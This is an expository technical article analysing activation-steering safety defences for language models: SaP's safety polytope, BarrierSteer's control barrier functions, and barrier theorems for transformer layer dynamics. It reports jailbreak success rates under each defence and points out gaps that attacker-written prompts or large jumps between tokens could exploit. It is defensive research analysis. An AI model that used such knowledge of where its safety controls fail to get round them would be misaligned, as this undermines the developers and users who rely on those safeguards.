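Unfamiliar prompts exposed a weakness in the third link, whether the boundary separates the right things. On Gemma, the average probability of Spanish fell to 0.61 for speeches from the European Parliament and to 0.29 for computer code. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probe was trained only on English and Spanish, so nothing in its training would place French on the English side, and the constraint may well have held while Gemma wrote in the wrong language.

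Cheng and Amo Alonso also noticed that LiSeCo works less well when the prompt already has the unwanted property, and they recommend it for prevention rather than correction. This is a serious limitation for safety because attackers write their own prompts.

### SaP: several constraints on learned features

A text can be unsafe for many reasons, and one flat boundary may not capture them all. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) therefore uses a polytope, a region enclosed by several flat faces, in a method called SaP (Safety Polytope). Each face represents one linear constraint, and a safe state must satisfy all of them.

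If the constraints were linear in the hidden state, an exact guarantee would still be possible. There is no one-line formula in general, because a step across one face can break another constraint, but standard solvers find the nearest point in a polytope if the polytope isn't empty. SaP's constraints are not linear in the hidden state, however. A learned "concept encoder" first turns the hidden state into 16,384 features, and the constraints apply to those:

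$$\tilde f(h) = \text{ReLU}(Ah + a), \qquad \phi_k\cdot \tilde f(h) \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $a$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The faces are flat in feature space but can be bent in hidden-state space.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, with features $f_1 = \max(0, h)$ and $f_2 = \max(0, -h)$, and the constraint is $f_1 + f_2 \ge 1$. This constraint is a half-space in the features, but in terms of $h$ the safe set has two separate pieces, $h \le -1$ and $h \ge 1$. At $h = 0$ both features are zero, and the half-space formula would move them to $(0.5, 0.5)$. No value of $h$ makes both features positive, so the controller can't move to a hidden state with those features.

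Chen and colleagues took the idea of a polytope from reinforcement learning. There, if each kind of harm is linear in the features and several ways of behaving are safe, then any mixture of them is safe too. The region spanned by safe examples therefore errs only on the side of caution. Computing this region exactly is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so SaP fits the faces as a classifier, and that assurance is lost. The main part of the training loss is

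$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa + \phi_k\cdot\tilde f - \xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa - \phi_z\cdot\tilde f + \xi_z\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A safe example adds to the loss unless it satisfies every constraint with a margin of $\kappa$. An unsafe example only has to violate one constraint, $z$. This is usually the one it already violates most, but the program reassigns some examples at random to bring more faces into use. Further terms keep the weights small and most features at zero. Some faces came to specialise, for instance in kidnapping or bullying, although the training labels said only "safe" or "unsafe".

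SaP is meant to steer to the nearest hidden state that satisfies all constraints. In practice, Chen and colleagues take 100 gradient steps to reduce the sum of two penalties, one for distance from the original state and one for violated constraints. They also include a term for constraints that already hold, but set it to zero for one of the three models. Whether the final state satisfies the constraints depends on how these terms are weighted. Suppose the state is a single number at 3 and the constraint is $h \le 1$. With a weight of 4 on violations, moving to 1 adds a distance penalty of 2 and removes a violation penalty of 8, so the state moves. With a weight of 0.25, the move removes a penalty of only 0.5, so the state stays at 3. Chen and colleagues used 0.25 for the model Ministral-8B. Its learned constraints may be much steeper than the one in this example, so the steering could still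 work, but unlike LiSeCo, SaP doesn't guarantee that the final state is in the polytope.

SaP nevertheless did well in its own tests. Over nine attack methods, the average attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer) fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Almost all of the 11.8% comes from one method, Adaptive Attack, which broke Qwen2-1.5B every time with or without SaP. The other eight succeeded less than 1.5% of the time. Training used examples from only the three most effective methods other than Adaptive Attack, so part of the protection carried over to attacks not used in training.

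Chen and colleagues also tested SaP without the encoder, which makes the constraints linear in the hidden state. Averaged over the seven attacks for which they give both results, the success rates were:

| Model | No defence | Linear in the hidden state | With the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

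The version that would permit an exact projection gave no protection on Ministral-8B and little on Llama2-7B. This doesn't quite test exact projection, because Chen and colleagues only describe steering by gradient steps.

A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better for steering. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network of similar size classified 97% of test examples correctly, against 91% for SaP's polytope. But GCG, an automated attack that searches for effective strings of text, succeeded 27% of the time when Chen and colleagues steered with that network and 0.4% of the time when they steered with SaP.

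The low figures for Ministral-8B call for some caution. Chen and colleagues report that SaP can make this model's output incoherent under many attacks, and an incoherent reply counts as a successful defence because it isn't harmful. They did not see this problem with ordinary questions.

They also say that the work lacks a rigorous theory. The closest they come is a bound on the number of labelled examples needed to learn a polytope with $t$ faces and margin $\gamma$, so that with confidence $1 - \delta$ it errs on a share of at most about $\epsilon$:

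$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{t\log t}{\gamma^2}\log^2\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\right).$$

The bound concerns the third link and assumes that some polytope perfectly separates safe from unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues call the bound's assumptions hard to verify. Perfect separation looks doubtful, since SaP correctly classified only 80% to 82% of a large and varied test set.

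In another comparison, which bears on the fourth link, they had the model write "Sorry" instead of steering it whenever the polytope classified a state as unsafe. On Ministral-8B this stopped nearly every attack, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to guessing. With steering it was 63.3%. The polytope must therefore have classified many harmless exam questions as unsafe, and steering their hidden states hardly affected the answers. Steering could leave a harmful answer unchanged in the same way.

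## What does the theorem behind nonlinear barrier steering prove?

LiSeCo's exact projection needs a flat boundary, and for a curved one there is usually no formula for the nearest safe state. In BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues use a control barrier function to recover a formula. The barrier inequality is linear in the input $u$ even when $b$ is nonlinear, because the controller computes the gradient at a single state and treats it as a fixed vector. BarrierSteer therefore needs to solve only a small quadratic program for each token.

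### Training the barriers

Each barrier $b_k$ is a neural network that reads the hidden state at layer 20 and returns one number. By default there are four of them. A state counts as safe if all four numbers are at or above a threshold $\delta$, normally zero. Training minimises the sum of two hinge losses, which are penalties that drop to zero once an example is on the correct side:

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k}\big[-b_k(h)\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\Big[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\Big]_+ .$$

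As in SaP's loss, the brackets keep only positive values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unsafe examples. Suppose the four barriers give 0.3, 0.1, 2 and $-0.2$ for some state. If the state is labeled "safe", the last barrier adds 0.2 to the loss. If it is labeled "unsafe" and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the loss is 0.3 and reaches zero once the lowest value falls to $-0.5$. An unsafe state has to violate only one constraint, as in SaP.

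These losses constrain the sign of a barrier much more than its size. If a set of barriers classifies every training example correctly, multiplying them all by ten leaves both losses at zero. A barrier value of $-2$ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm, and neither does a guaranteed percentage reduction in that value.

### From two hidden states to a correction

A barrier condition needs an equation for how the state moves. Tran and colleagues choose this equation by assumption rather than training a model of the motion. They set the drift $f$ to zero and let the input act directly on every component, which gives $\dot h = u$. They reason that the controller can edit the hidden state in any way. Under this equation, almost any differentiable function qualifies as a barrier.

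The language model's own motion enters only as the intended input. The controller takes the last change in the hidden state,

$$u_0 = h_t - h_{t-1},$$

as an estimate of the velocity, with one token as the unit of time. It then looks for the nearest velocity that meets the barrier condition, and applies it from the previous state:

$$\min_u \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(h_t)\cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0, \qquad h_t' = h_{t-1} + u.$$

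If $u_0$ already satisfies the condition, then $h_t' = h_t$ and nothing changes. Otherwise the solution is the same as for the safety filter. With $a = \nabla b(h_t)\cdot u_0 + \alpha\, b(h_t)$, the steered state is

$$h_t' = h_t + \max\!\left(0,\; -\frac{a}{\|\nabla b(h_t)\|^2}\right)\nabla b(h_t).$$

In the two-number example, the barrier was $b(h) = 1 - 2h_1 + h_2$, with gradient $(-2, 1)$. If the previous state is $(1, 2)$, where $b = 1$, and the new state is $(2, 1)$, where $b = -2$, then the velocity is $(1, -1)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, we get $a = -3 - 0.2 = -3.2$. The correction is $0.64 \times (-2, 1)$, which moves the state to $(0.72, 1.64)$, where $b = 1.2$. The smallest correction that reaches safety would stop at $b = 0$. BarrierSteer goes further because it cancels the whole drop of 3 between the two states and then adds 0.2.

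The formula printed in the paper's appendix gives a different answer. Tran and colleagues write the size of the correction with a quantity equal to $a$ inside the bracket $[\cdot]_+$, which stands for the positive part in their training loss. If the bracket has the same meaning in the appendix, the correction is zero whenever $a$ is negative, which is when the state needs one. When $a$ is positive and the state needs no correction, the formula moves it in the unsafe direction until it only just satisfies the constraint. The derivation requires the negative part, $\min(0, a)$. The printed version is most likely a misprint, since a program that followed it would leave the worst violations uncorrected.

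### Merging several barriers into one

With many barriers the quadratic program becomes slow. In Tran and colleagues' timings, 60 barriers took about 275 milliseconds per token when the program handled them separately, and 9 milliseconds after merging them into one. The merged barrier is a smooth version of the minimum:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa(b_k(h)-\delta)} .$$

When $\kappa$ is large, the lowest barrier dominates the sum, so $B$ is close to the true minimum. $B$ never exceeds the minimum and is at most $(\ln K)/\kappa$ below it. Therefore, if $B \ge 0$, every barrier is at or above its threshold.

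The reverse isn't true, because $B$ can be negative even when every barrier classifies the state as safe. For example, if two barriers have values 0.5 and 0.2 and $\delta = 0$, then $B$ is $-0.35$ with $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 10$ it is 0.195, close to the minimum of 0.2. The merged safe set, where $B \ge 0$, is therefore smaller than the set of states that all the barriers classify as safe.

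The main experiments use four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, so the gap is at most 0.014, which hardly matters. In another experiment, Tran and colleagues merged 14 barriers, one for each category of harm, with $\kappa = 0.01$, and there the gap can reach 264. If all 14 barriers equal 1, meaning each classifies the state as safe, $B$ is about $-263$. The hinge losses don't push barriers up to values in the hundreds, so the merged safe set in this experiment may contain few states or none, in which case a theorem about staying inside that set would apply to almost no states.

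The small $\kappa$ also makes the corrections much bigger. Suppose one of the 14 barriers falls to $-1$ while the others stay at 1. Raising that barrier by 1 would be enough to satisfy its constraint, but with $\alpha = 1$, the value used here, the condition requires $B$ to rise by about 263 per token. The experiment produced the least harmful text at small values of $\kappa$. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the controller taking more of the constraints into account, but the larger corrections could be another reason. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B with fixed $\alpha$, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 cut accuracy on the MMLU exam from 71% to 44%, which suggests that heavy smoothing can damage the hidden states.

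### Theorem 1 and its proof

In the version of May 2026, Theorem 1 concerns the merged barrier. Let $h$ be the state before the correction and $h'$ the state after it. The theorem has two parts:

- If $h$ is in the merged safe set, the correction preserves the barrier condition, and the set is "locally forward invariant".
- If $h$ is outside the set, the violation shrinks exponentially towards zero.

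The proof assumes that the barriers are continuously differentiable, that the hidden state's evolution over one step is locally Lipschitz, and that the difference $h_t - h_{t-1}$ approximates this evolution well.

It begins with the quadratic program. The chosen input $u^*$ satisfies the program's constraint, so

$$\nabla B(h)\cdot u^* + \alpha B(h) \ge 0.$$

Since the assumed equation is $\dot h = u^*$, the first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, and therefore $\dot B \ge -\alpha B$. The comparison lemma, applied over one token, then gives

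$$B(h') \ge e^{-\alpha}B(h).$$

If $B(h)$ is zero or greater, so is $B(h')$. For a state outside the set, with the violation defined as $V = -B$, the same inequality becomes $V(h') \le e^{-\alpha}V(h)$. Because $B$ never exceeds any individual barrier minus the threshold, $B(h') \ge 0$ also means that every barrier classifies $h'$ as safe.

This is the standard barrier proof. Its only link to the real language model is the assumption about the difference between two states, and it doesn't involve the training data, the network's layers or the sampler.

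Two steps of the proof require more than the listed assumptions. The first inequality requires that a suitable $u^*$ exists, but none exists where $B$ is negative and its gradient is zero. If the unsafe region is bounded, a smooth barrier has at least one such state, at its lowest point inside the region. The comparison lemma also requires $\dot B \ge -\alpha B$ throughout the step, but the program enforces it only at the starting state. For a curved barrier, the gradient may be quite different by the end of the step.

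In the February 2026 version, Tran and colleagues stated a stronger theorem, that a hidden state starting in the safe set would stay there for all time, and added in brackets "i.e., safety guarantees for LLM". The theorem let the state start anywhere all individual barriers are satisfied, but the proof assumed that the merged barrier is also zero or greater at the start. The example with $\kappa = 1$ shows that this assumption can be false. The May version corrects the mistake by stating the result for the merged safe set, and it replaces "for all time" with a claim about a single local step.

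### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

BarrierSteer first checks the individual barriers at the new state $h_t$ and solves for a correction only if at least one is already negative. Inside the safe set, nothing enforces the condition that $B$ may fall only slowly near the boundary, so a state can go from deep inside the set to far outside it in one token. The algorithm therefore corrects a violation after it occurs instead of preventing it, but it does so before the remaining layers use the state.

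This could still keep states safe, since the projection in LiSeCo also acts only after a violation. But that projection always ends on the boundary, while BarrierSteer's correction may not, because the controller computes the barrier and its gradient at $h_t$ but adds the resulting step to $h_{t-1}$. The proof uses the same state $h$ for both.

For a linear barrier the consequence is easy to calculate. The gradient is then the same everywhere, and an active correction makes $\nabla B\cdot u^*$ exactly equal to $-\alpha B(h_t)$. Adding this step to the previous state gives

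$$B(h_t') = B(h_{t-1}) - \alpha B(h_t).$$

Here $B(h_t)$ is negative, so the second term adds a little to the previous value. The new state is therefore safe if the previous one was, but it can still be unsafe if the previous one was unsafe. For example, with $B(h_{t-1}) = -2$, $B(h_t) = -3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the steered state has $B = -1.97$, whereas the projection would have brought $B$ to zero.

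It therefore matters which previous state the program stores. The February version replaces each stored state with its steered version before moving on, but the pseudocode in the May version has no line that does this. The table shows a linear barrier with $\alpha = 0.1$ over four tokens. For simplicity, it assumes the model produces the same states whatever the controller does. The first previous state is safe, with $B = 1$.

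| Token | $B$ before steering | After steering, if the program stores steered states | After steering, if it stores original states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
| 4 | −4 | 2.2 | −2.6 |

If the program stores steered states and the first state is safe, a linear barrier guarantees that every later state at that layer is safe, however far the state jumps between tokens. Applying the formula above token by token proves this, without assuming that the states change smoothly. If the program stores the original states, the protection can fail at the second unsafe state in a row.

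Even the better variant needs the reply to start in a safe state, and an attacker writes the prompt that determines that state. In the May pseudocode, read literally, the first state of the reply and its "previous" state are both the last hidden state of the prompt, so their difference is zero and there is no motion to cancel. For a linear barrier with $\alpha = 0.01$, if a prompt puts this state at $B = -2$, the correction moves it only to $-1.98$. The model uses that state to choose the first word of its answer, where a refusal would normally begin.

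Tran and colleagues' barriers are not linear, and curvature adds another way to fail. Let the hidden state be a single number and let $b(h) = h^2 - 1$, so that the states between $-1$ and $1$ are unsafe. The model jumps from $-1.5$, which is safe, to $0.5$, where $b = -0.75$. The algorithm notices the violation and sets up the quadratic program. The gradient at $0.5$ is 1 and the estimated velocity is 2, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the condition reads

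$$1\times 2 + 0.1\times(-0.75) = 1.925 \ge 0.$$

The condition holds, so the controller makes no correction, and the later layers produce the next token from the state at $0.5$, which is inside the unsafe region. Making no correction would be sensible for a car moving to the right, because it would soon leave the region on the far side, but a hidden state has no momentum to carry it out.

The February version would have prevented this jump. It computed the barrier and its gradient at the previous state, $-1.5$, which would have limited the step to about 0.04. This is also closer to the proof, which uses the gradient at the starting point. The advantage of using the gradient at the new state is that it gives the direction in which the barrier rises fastest from the state that needs correcting. With either choice, a finite step can still be unsafe for some curved barriers.

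### Can the theorem explain why the method works?

For a state outside the safe set, the theorem's rate depends only on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Violation remaining after one token | Tokens needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 693 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 1 |

Tran and colleagues say they used $\alpha = 0.01$ for their main results, but the averages they report for Ministral-8B and Llama2-7B match their runs with $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the violation shrinks by at least 1% per token. Up to half of it can therefore remain after 69 tokens, or about 50 English words, which is enough for a model to write a good part of a dangerous recipe.

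The measured effect is much larger than expected from this rate. With $\alpha = 0.001$, where halving a violation would take nearly 700 tokens, the average success rate of static attacks fell from 23.9% to 0.2% on Qwen2-1.5B and from 19.5% to 3.1% on Gemma-2-9B. If the slow return to the safe set caused these drops, such a small $\alpha$ should have had hardly any effect. The results on Ministral-8B fit the theorem better. The attack success rate fell from 51.2% without a defence to 18.2% at $\alpha = 0.001$, 8.6% at 0.01 and 0.8% at 0.1, though the results at the two smallest values varied a lot between training runs.

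The arithmetic of the update suggests a simpler explanation. In the two-number example, the correction raised $b$ by 3.2, of which 3 came from cancelling the model's step and 0.2 from $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the correction would still have been 3.002. When a model jumps from a safe state to an unsafe one, BarrierSteer undoes nearly all of the jump in the direction that affects the barrier's value, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This would explain the strong results at tiny values of $\alpha$, provided that many attacks start from a safe state. A run with $\alpha = 0$, which would only cancel the motion, could test this, but the published comparison starts at 0.001.

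Another experiment by Tran and colleagues shows that detecting unsafe states is not enough. They used the learned barrier on Gemma-2-9B only as a trigger, adding a fixed steering vector whenever it detected an unsafe state. Attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% with no defence and 0% with BarrierSteer. So the direction or size of the correction matters, and the barrier's gradient seems to be a much better guide than a fixed vector. This is good evidence for the method's design, but following a classifier's gradient doesn't require a theorem about forward invariance, and the experiment doesn't test whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

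### What Tran and colleagues now claim

The claims have become more modest with each revision. An early abstract for *BarrierSteer*, listed by ICLR 2026, called for safety mechanisms "supported by rigorous theoretical guarantees" and presented the method as an efficient way to enforce such guarantees. The introduction to the February version still described "provable guarantees on safe behavior", but near the end of that version Tran and colleagues conceded that the guarantees apply to hidden states and that a state classified as safe can still lead to unsafe text. They also wrote that treating the model as a simple dynamical system ignores attention and the interactions between layers.

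In the May version, the guarantees depend on the learned barriers "accurately representing the intended safety concepts". The abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference presents *BarrierSteer* as a response to a need for "theoretically grounded" mechanisms and no longer uses the word "guarantees" to describe them.

In an appendix to the May version, Tran and colleagues explain that they claim no worst-case guarantee because it would require a perfect barrier for every possible prompt and reply, and safety data are finite. They also concede that one update moves the state towards the safe set but may not bring it inside, and they rely on experiments to show that one step is usually enough. This concession is hard to reconcile with the first part of their theorem unless the theorem describes only the idealised equation, not the algorithm.

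They defend that equation as local. At every token, the controller reads the actual hidden state, estimates the velocity again and computes a new correction, rather than using the equation to predict a whole reply. Errors in an old estimate therefore do not carry over into a long forecast. This is a fair reply to the objection that $\dot h = u$ is a poor model of a language model over many tokens. Engineers rely on the same kind of feedback when their equations are only roughly right.

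But feedback helps only if each correction can handle how far the system moves before the next one. An engineer can bound that movement with a model of the drift and a known interval between measurements. Between two of BarrierSteer's corrections, the language model samples a token and computes a new hidden state. The equation $\dot h = u$ has no term for this change, so the theorem doesn't limit how far outside the safe set the next state can land.

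## Can a barrier theorem be proved for the transformer's own dynamics?

Some researchers write an equation for the language model's own dynamics, which BarrierSteer's equation leaves out. Layers take the place of time in this equation, and the state moves from layer to layer while the model computes one token, as in LiSeCo. The attention and feed-forward blocks determine the drift term.

### Layers as steps through time

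Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If the update is small, this looks like one step of Euler's method, a standard way to solve differential equations on a computer by replacing a smooth path with short straight steps. Shrinking the step $\tau$ turns the layers back into a smooth path:

$$y(t+\tau) = y(t) + \tau F(t, y(t)) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \dot y = F(t, y).$$

The function $F$ depends on $t$ because every layer has its own weights. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) uses this idea to treat the vectors at different positions as particles that influence one another through attention. Papers in this area call the vectors "tokens", so a token here is a moving hidden state, not a piece of text. Most study how the tokens move without steering. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) finds that in a simplified model, the tokens spend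 a long time in several clusters and eventually merge into one.

The original transformer rescales each vector after adding the update, which keeps every token on a sphere, or on an ellipsoid if some directions are weighted more than others. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) compares several designs, including one that rescales only the input to each block. In that design, which the Llama models used in much of the steering research share, the vector can grow or shrink freely, so it doesn't stay on any fixed surface. Even for the original design, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) derives the sphere only when the learned scale is the same for every component. For arbitrary scales, it only conjectures that the tokens lie on a similar closed surface.

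It is also unclear how well a smooth path describes a network with a few dozen layers. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves that the layer-by-layer path approaches a smooth one as the steps shrink, if the weights also approach a limit that varies smoothly with depth. This result is about a sequence of deeper and deeper networks, so it doesn't bound the error for a particular 32-layer model. The condition on the weights may not hold either, because nothing in ordinary training makes neighbouring layers similar. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) describes converting trained models to continuous depth. The conversion started from the original weights, but further training adapted them to the new way of computing the updates.

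### Steering the first token to control the last

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, give a barrier theorem for a model of this kind. The text so far has $k$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_k$, on an ellipsoid. The controller sets the velocity of $y_1$, and the network moves all the others:

$$\dot y_1 = \Pi_{y_1} u, \qquad \dot y_i = \Pi_{y_i}\big(\text{attention}_i(t, y) + \text{feedforward}(t, y_i)\big) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, k.$$

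Here $\Pi$ removes any part of the velocity that would take a token off the ellipsoid. Silvestre and colleagues add feed-forward blocks, which the model they build on lacked. They compare the controlled token to a prefix, extra text that a developer puts before a prompt to discourage toxic replies. The controlled token is a single vector that the controller moves as the computation passes through the layers.

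The safety constraint applies to $y_k$, because the model predicts the next token from it. A classifier gives a toxicity score $s(y_k)$ to the text with the predicted token appended, and the barrier function is

$$b(y) = \gamma - s(y_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is the highest score allowed.

The input $u$ reaches this barrier only through a chain of effects. It changes the velocity of $y_1$, which over time changes the position of $y_1$. Attention then changes the velocity of $y_k$, and only that changes the rate at which $b$ rises or falls. The relative degree is therefore two, as it was for the car driving towards a wall, and the remedy is also the same. Silvestre and colleagues define $b_2 = \dot b + \alpha(b)$ and require $\dot b_2 \ge -\alpha_2(b_2)$. The part of $\dot b_2$ that the controller can influence is

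$$-\nabla s(y_k)\cdot \psi\, \Pi_{y_1}u,$$

where the matrix $\psi$ describes how a small movement of $y_1$ changes the velocity of $y_k$.

This term is useful only if neither factor cancels the input. The theorem therefore assumes that $\psi$ is surjective, which means the controller can change the velocity of $y_k$ in any direction along the ellipsoid by moving $y_1$ in a suitable direction. It also assumes that the gradient of $s$ can be zero only at states strictly inside the safe set, and that inputs can be as large as necessary. Under these assumptions, some input always satisfies the inequality. If the computation starts with $b \ge 0$ and $b_2 \ge 0$, and the controller always chooses such an input, the toxicity score stays at or below $\gamma$ at every depth.

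Silvestre and colleagues combine this theorem with a result about $\psi$ and conclude that $b$ is a barrier function for "almost every" choice of attention weights, provided the score is smooth and meets the gradient condition. This conclusion is more ambitious than a theorem for $\dot h = u$, because the equation includes the attention and feed-forward blocks that the controller must counteract, but it still does not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

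The theorem covers one pass through the layers, and the starting conditions have to hold again for every new token. When a pass starts, $y_k$ still represents the last word of the text so far, not a prediction of the next one. If a user's prompt ends with an insult, the classifier may give that starting vector a high toxicity score, and then the theorem doesn't cover the first word of the reply. The constraint is also stricter than necessary. Only the final position of $y_k$ determines the next word, so a path that crossed the boundary halfway through the layers and came back would do no harm.

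Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller outside the scope of their paper, and they report no experiment.

### What "almost every parameter" means

The result about $\psi$ is for one fixed state, meaning one position for each token at one depth. For that state, the attention weights that make $\psi$ fail to be surjective form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in it. The argument uses the determinant of a matrix from which one obtains $\psi$. This determinant is an analytic function of the weights (a power series describes it near every point) and is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

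In a trained model, however, the weights are fixed and the state moves. As a simpler example, for any fixed number $x$, almost every number $w$ differs from $x$. But if $w$ is fixed at 0.3 and $x$ moves smoothly from 0 to 1, $x$ must pass through $w$. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the same point about $\psi$ in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. The exceptional weights may differ for each state, so verifying the condition for a particular trained model requires checking it throughout the region that the states visit.

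On an ellipsoid, that check can't succeed everywhere. If every token except $y_1$ stays fixed, the strength of attention's push on $y_k$ in a chosen direction depends only on $y_1$. Because the ellipsoid is a closed surface, this push reaches a maximum at some position of $y_1$. At that position, a small movement of $y_1$ doesn't change the push to first order, so $\psi$ isn't surjective there. This is true for all weights.

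The theorem requires surjectivity on the whole set of permitted starting states, which includes these positions. Where the toxicity score is lowest, its gradient is zero, so both starting conditions hold wherever $y_1$ is, including at the maximum. So if any safe states exist, no choice of weights satisfies the surjectivity assumption as stated.

This might be a technicality that a better theorem could get around, but the maximum also limits what any controller can do. A larger input moves $y_1$ faster without making its greatest possible pull on $y_k$ any stronger. Take two tokens on a circle at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let attention weigh both equally. Suppose that the feed-forward block turns the last token at a constant rate of 0.8. Then

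$$\dot\theta_2 = \tfrac12 \sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + 0.8.$$

The sine is never below $-1$, so $\theta_2$ increases at a rate of at least 0.3 whatever the controller does. If the safe set consists of the angles within 60 degrees (1.05 radians) of zero, a token that starts in the middle leaves it after at most 3.5 units of time. A score of $1 - \cos\theta_2$ with a threshold of 0.5 gives this safe set and meets the gradient condition. Slightly different attention weights would give nearly the same pull, so the failure isn't one of the rare exceptions that "almost every" excludes. The conclusion of Silvestre and colleagues, which puts no limit on the strength of the feed-forward block, is therefore wrong as stated. A corrected version would have to require that the first token can pull hard enough.

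That condition gets harder to meet as the text gets longer. If the last token spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, the first token gets only a thousandth of that attention. Attention in real models is uneven, so the first token might have more influence, but we can't tell how much from the theorem.

### Keeping a distance from the boundary

Singh and colleagues start from the same equations but state their theorem more carefully. It applies only in a region where $\psi$ is surjective and the gradient of the score is not zero, and only until the state leaves that region. In the two-token example, a controller designed to hold back the last token would drive the first towards the position of greatest pull. The required inputs would grow without bound as the first token approached that position, where the guarantee would end.

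Their main addition is a margin. The earlier theorem allows $b$ to come as close to zero as it likes, so a small error could carry the state across the boundary. Singh and colleagues want $b$ to stay above a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. For this they use a barrier Lyapunov function, which becomes infinite at the edge of the permitted region. One of their choices is

$$V(b) = \ln\frac{b}{b - \varepsilon}.$$

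If $V$ stays finite, $b$ can't reach $\varepsilon$. The controller enforces the condition

$$\dot V \le -\beta\big(V(b) - V(b_c)\big),$$

where $b_c$ is a target distance larger than $\varepsilon$. In terms of $b$, this is a minimum rate of change:

$$\dot b \ge w(b) = \frac{\beta\big(V(b) - V(b_c)\big)}{|V'(b)|}.$$

With the settings from their simulation, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $b_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, the formula gives these rates:

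| Distance from the boundary, $b$ | Minimum rate of change, $w(b)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 0.50 | −0.73 |

Below the target, $b$ must rise. Above it, $b$ may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0.3. This leads to what Singh and colleagues call a clearance floor:

$$b(t) \ge \min\big(b(0),\, b_c\big).$$

A pass that starts at 0.2 never goes below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.45 never goes below 0.3.

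The starting state must also meet the rate. If $b$ is 0.2 when the computation begins, it must already be rising at 0.12, because the controller can't change $\dot b$ immediately. Singh and colleagues note that a program could check this before generation. They don't say what the program should do with a prompt that fails, which is when a safety filter would be most needed.

A margin also helps with classifiers that aren't smooth enough for the theorem. The filter can use a smooth copy of the classifier, with a margin large enough to make up for any difference between their scores. For example, if the scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 for the copy leaves at least 0.06 for the original. This protects against errors in copying the classifier, but not against toxic text that the original classifier misses.

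Singh and colleagues derive a limit on the disturbances that the guarantee can tolerate. Suppose the input that reaches the first token differs from the intended one by at most $\delta$, and let $L$ be the greatest effect that one unit of input can have on $\dot b_2$. With the simulation's settings, the highest value of $w(b)$ below the target is about 0.117. As long as $L\delta$ is no larger than this, some floor above $\varepsilon$ remains for passes that start high enough. If $L\delta = 0.05$, the floor drops from 0.30 to about 0.27. If the engineer knows $L$ and $\delta$, the filter can instead add $L\delta$ to its constraint and keep the original floor.

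The budget covers only errors in the input to the first token. An error in the equations for attention or the feed-forward blocks acts directly on the last token, where the controller can't cancel it immediately. Singh and colleagues sketch how one might treat such errors but don't claim a theorem. These errors would probably matter more for a real language model, since the equations are only an approximation.

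Singh and colleagues say that their model omits several features of real language models, including discrete layers, finite numerical precision, causal masking (which stops tokens from attending to later ones) and the sampling of words. (Silvestre and colleagues state their result for causal attention as well, since the last token can attend to the first with or without masking.) The controller must also act continuously and without limits on its input. Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees concern the mathematical model and the toxicity score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model. They leave even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to future work.

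### Two tokens on a circle

Singh and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation small enough to analyse completely, with two tokens on a circle and one attention head. The toxicity score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a chosen "safe" direction. The threshold is 0.5, so the last token counts as safe when it is within 60 degrees of that direction. They compared their margin filter with an ordinary barrier filter based on work by Silvestre and colleagues. They ran 150 trials from different starting positions, all of which met the theorem's starting conditions. They also tested both filters against worst-case disturbances, with 40 trials at each disturbance strength.

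| | Barrier filter | Margin filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach, as a value of $b$ | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| The same, as an angle from the safe direction | 55° | 33° |
| Trials that crossed the boundary, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the margin of 0.1, no disturbance | no margin set | 1.3% |
| Average size of the input (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
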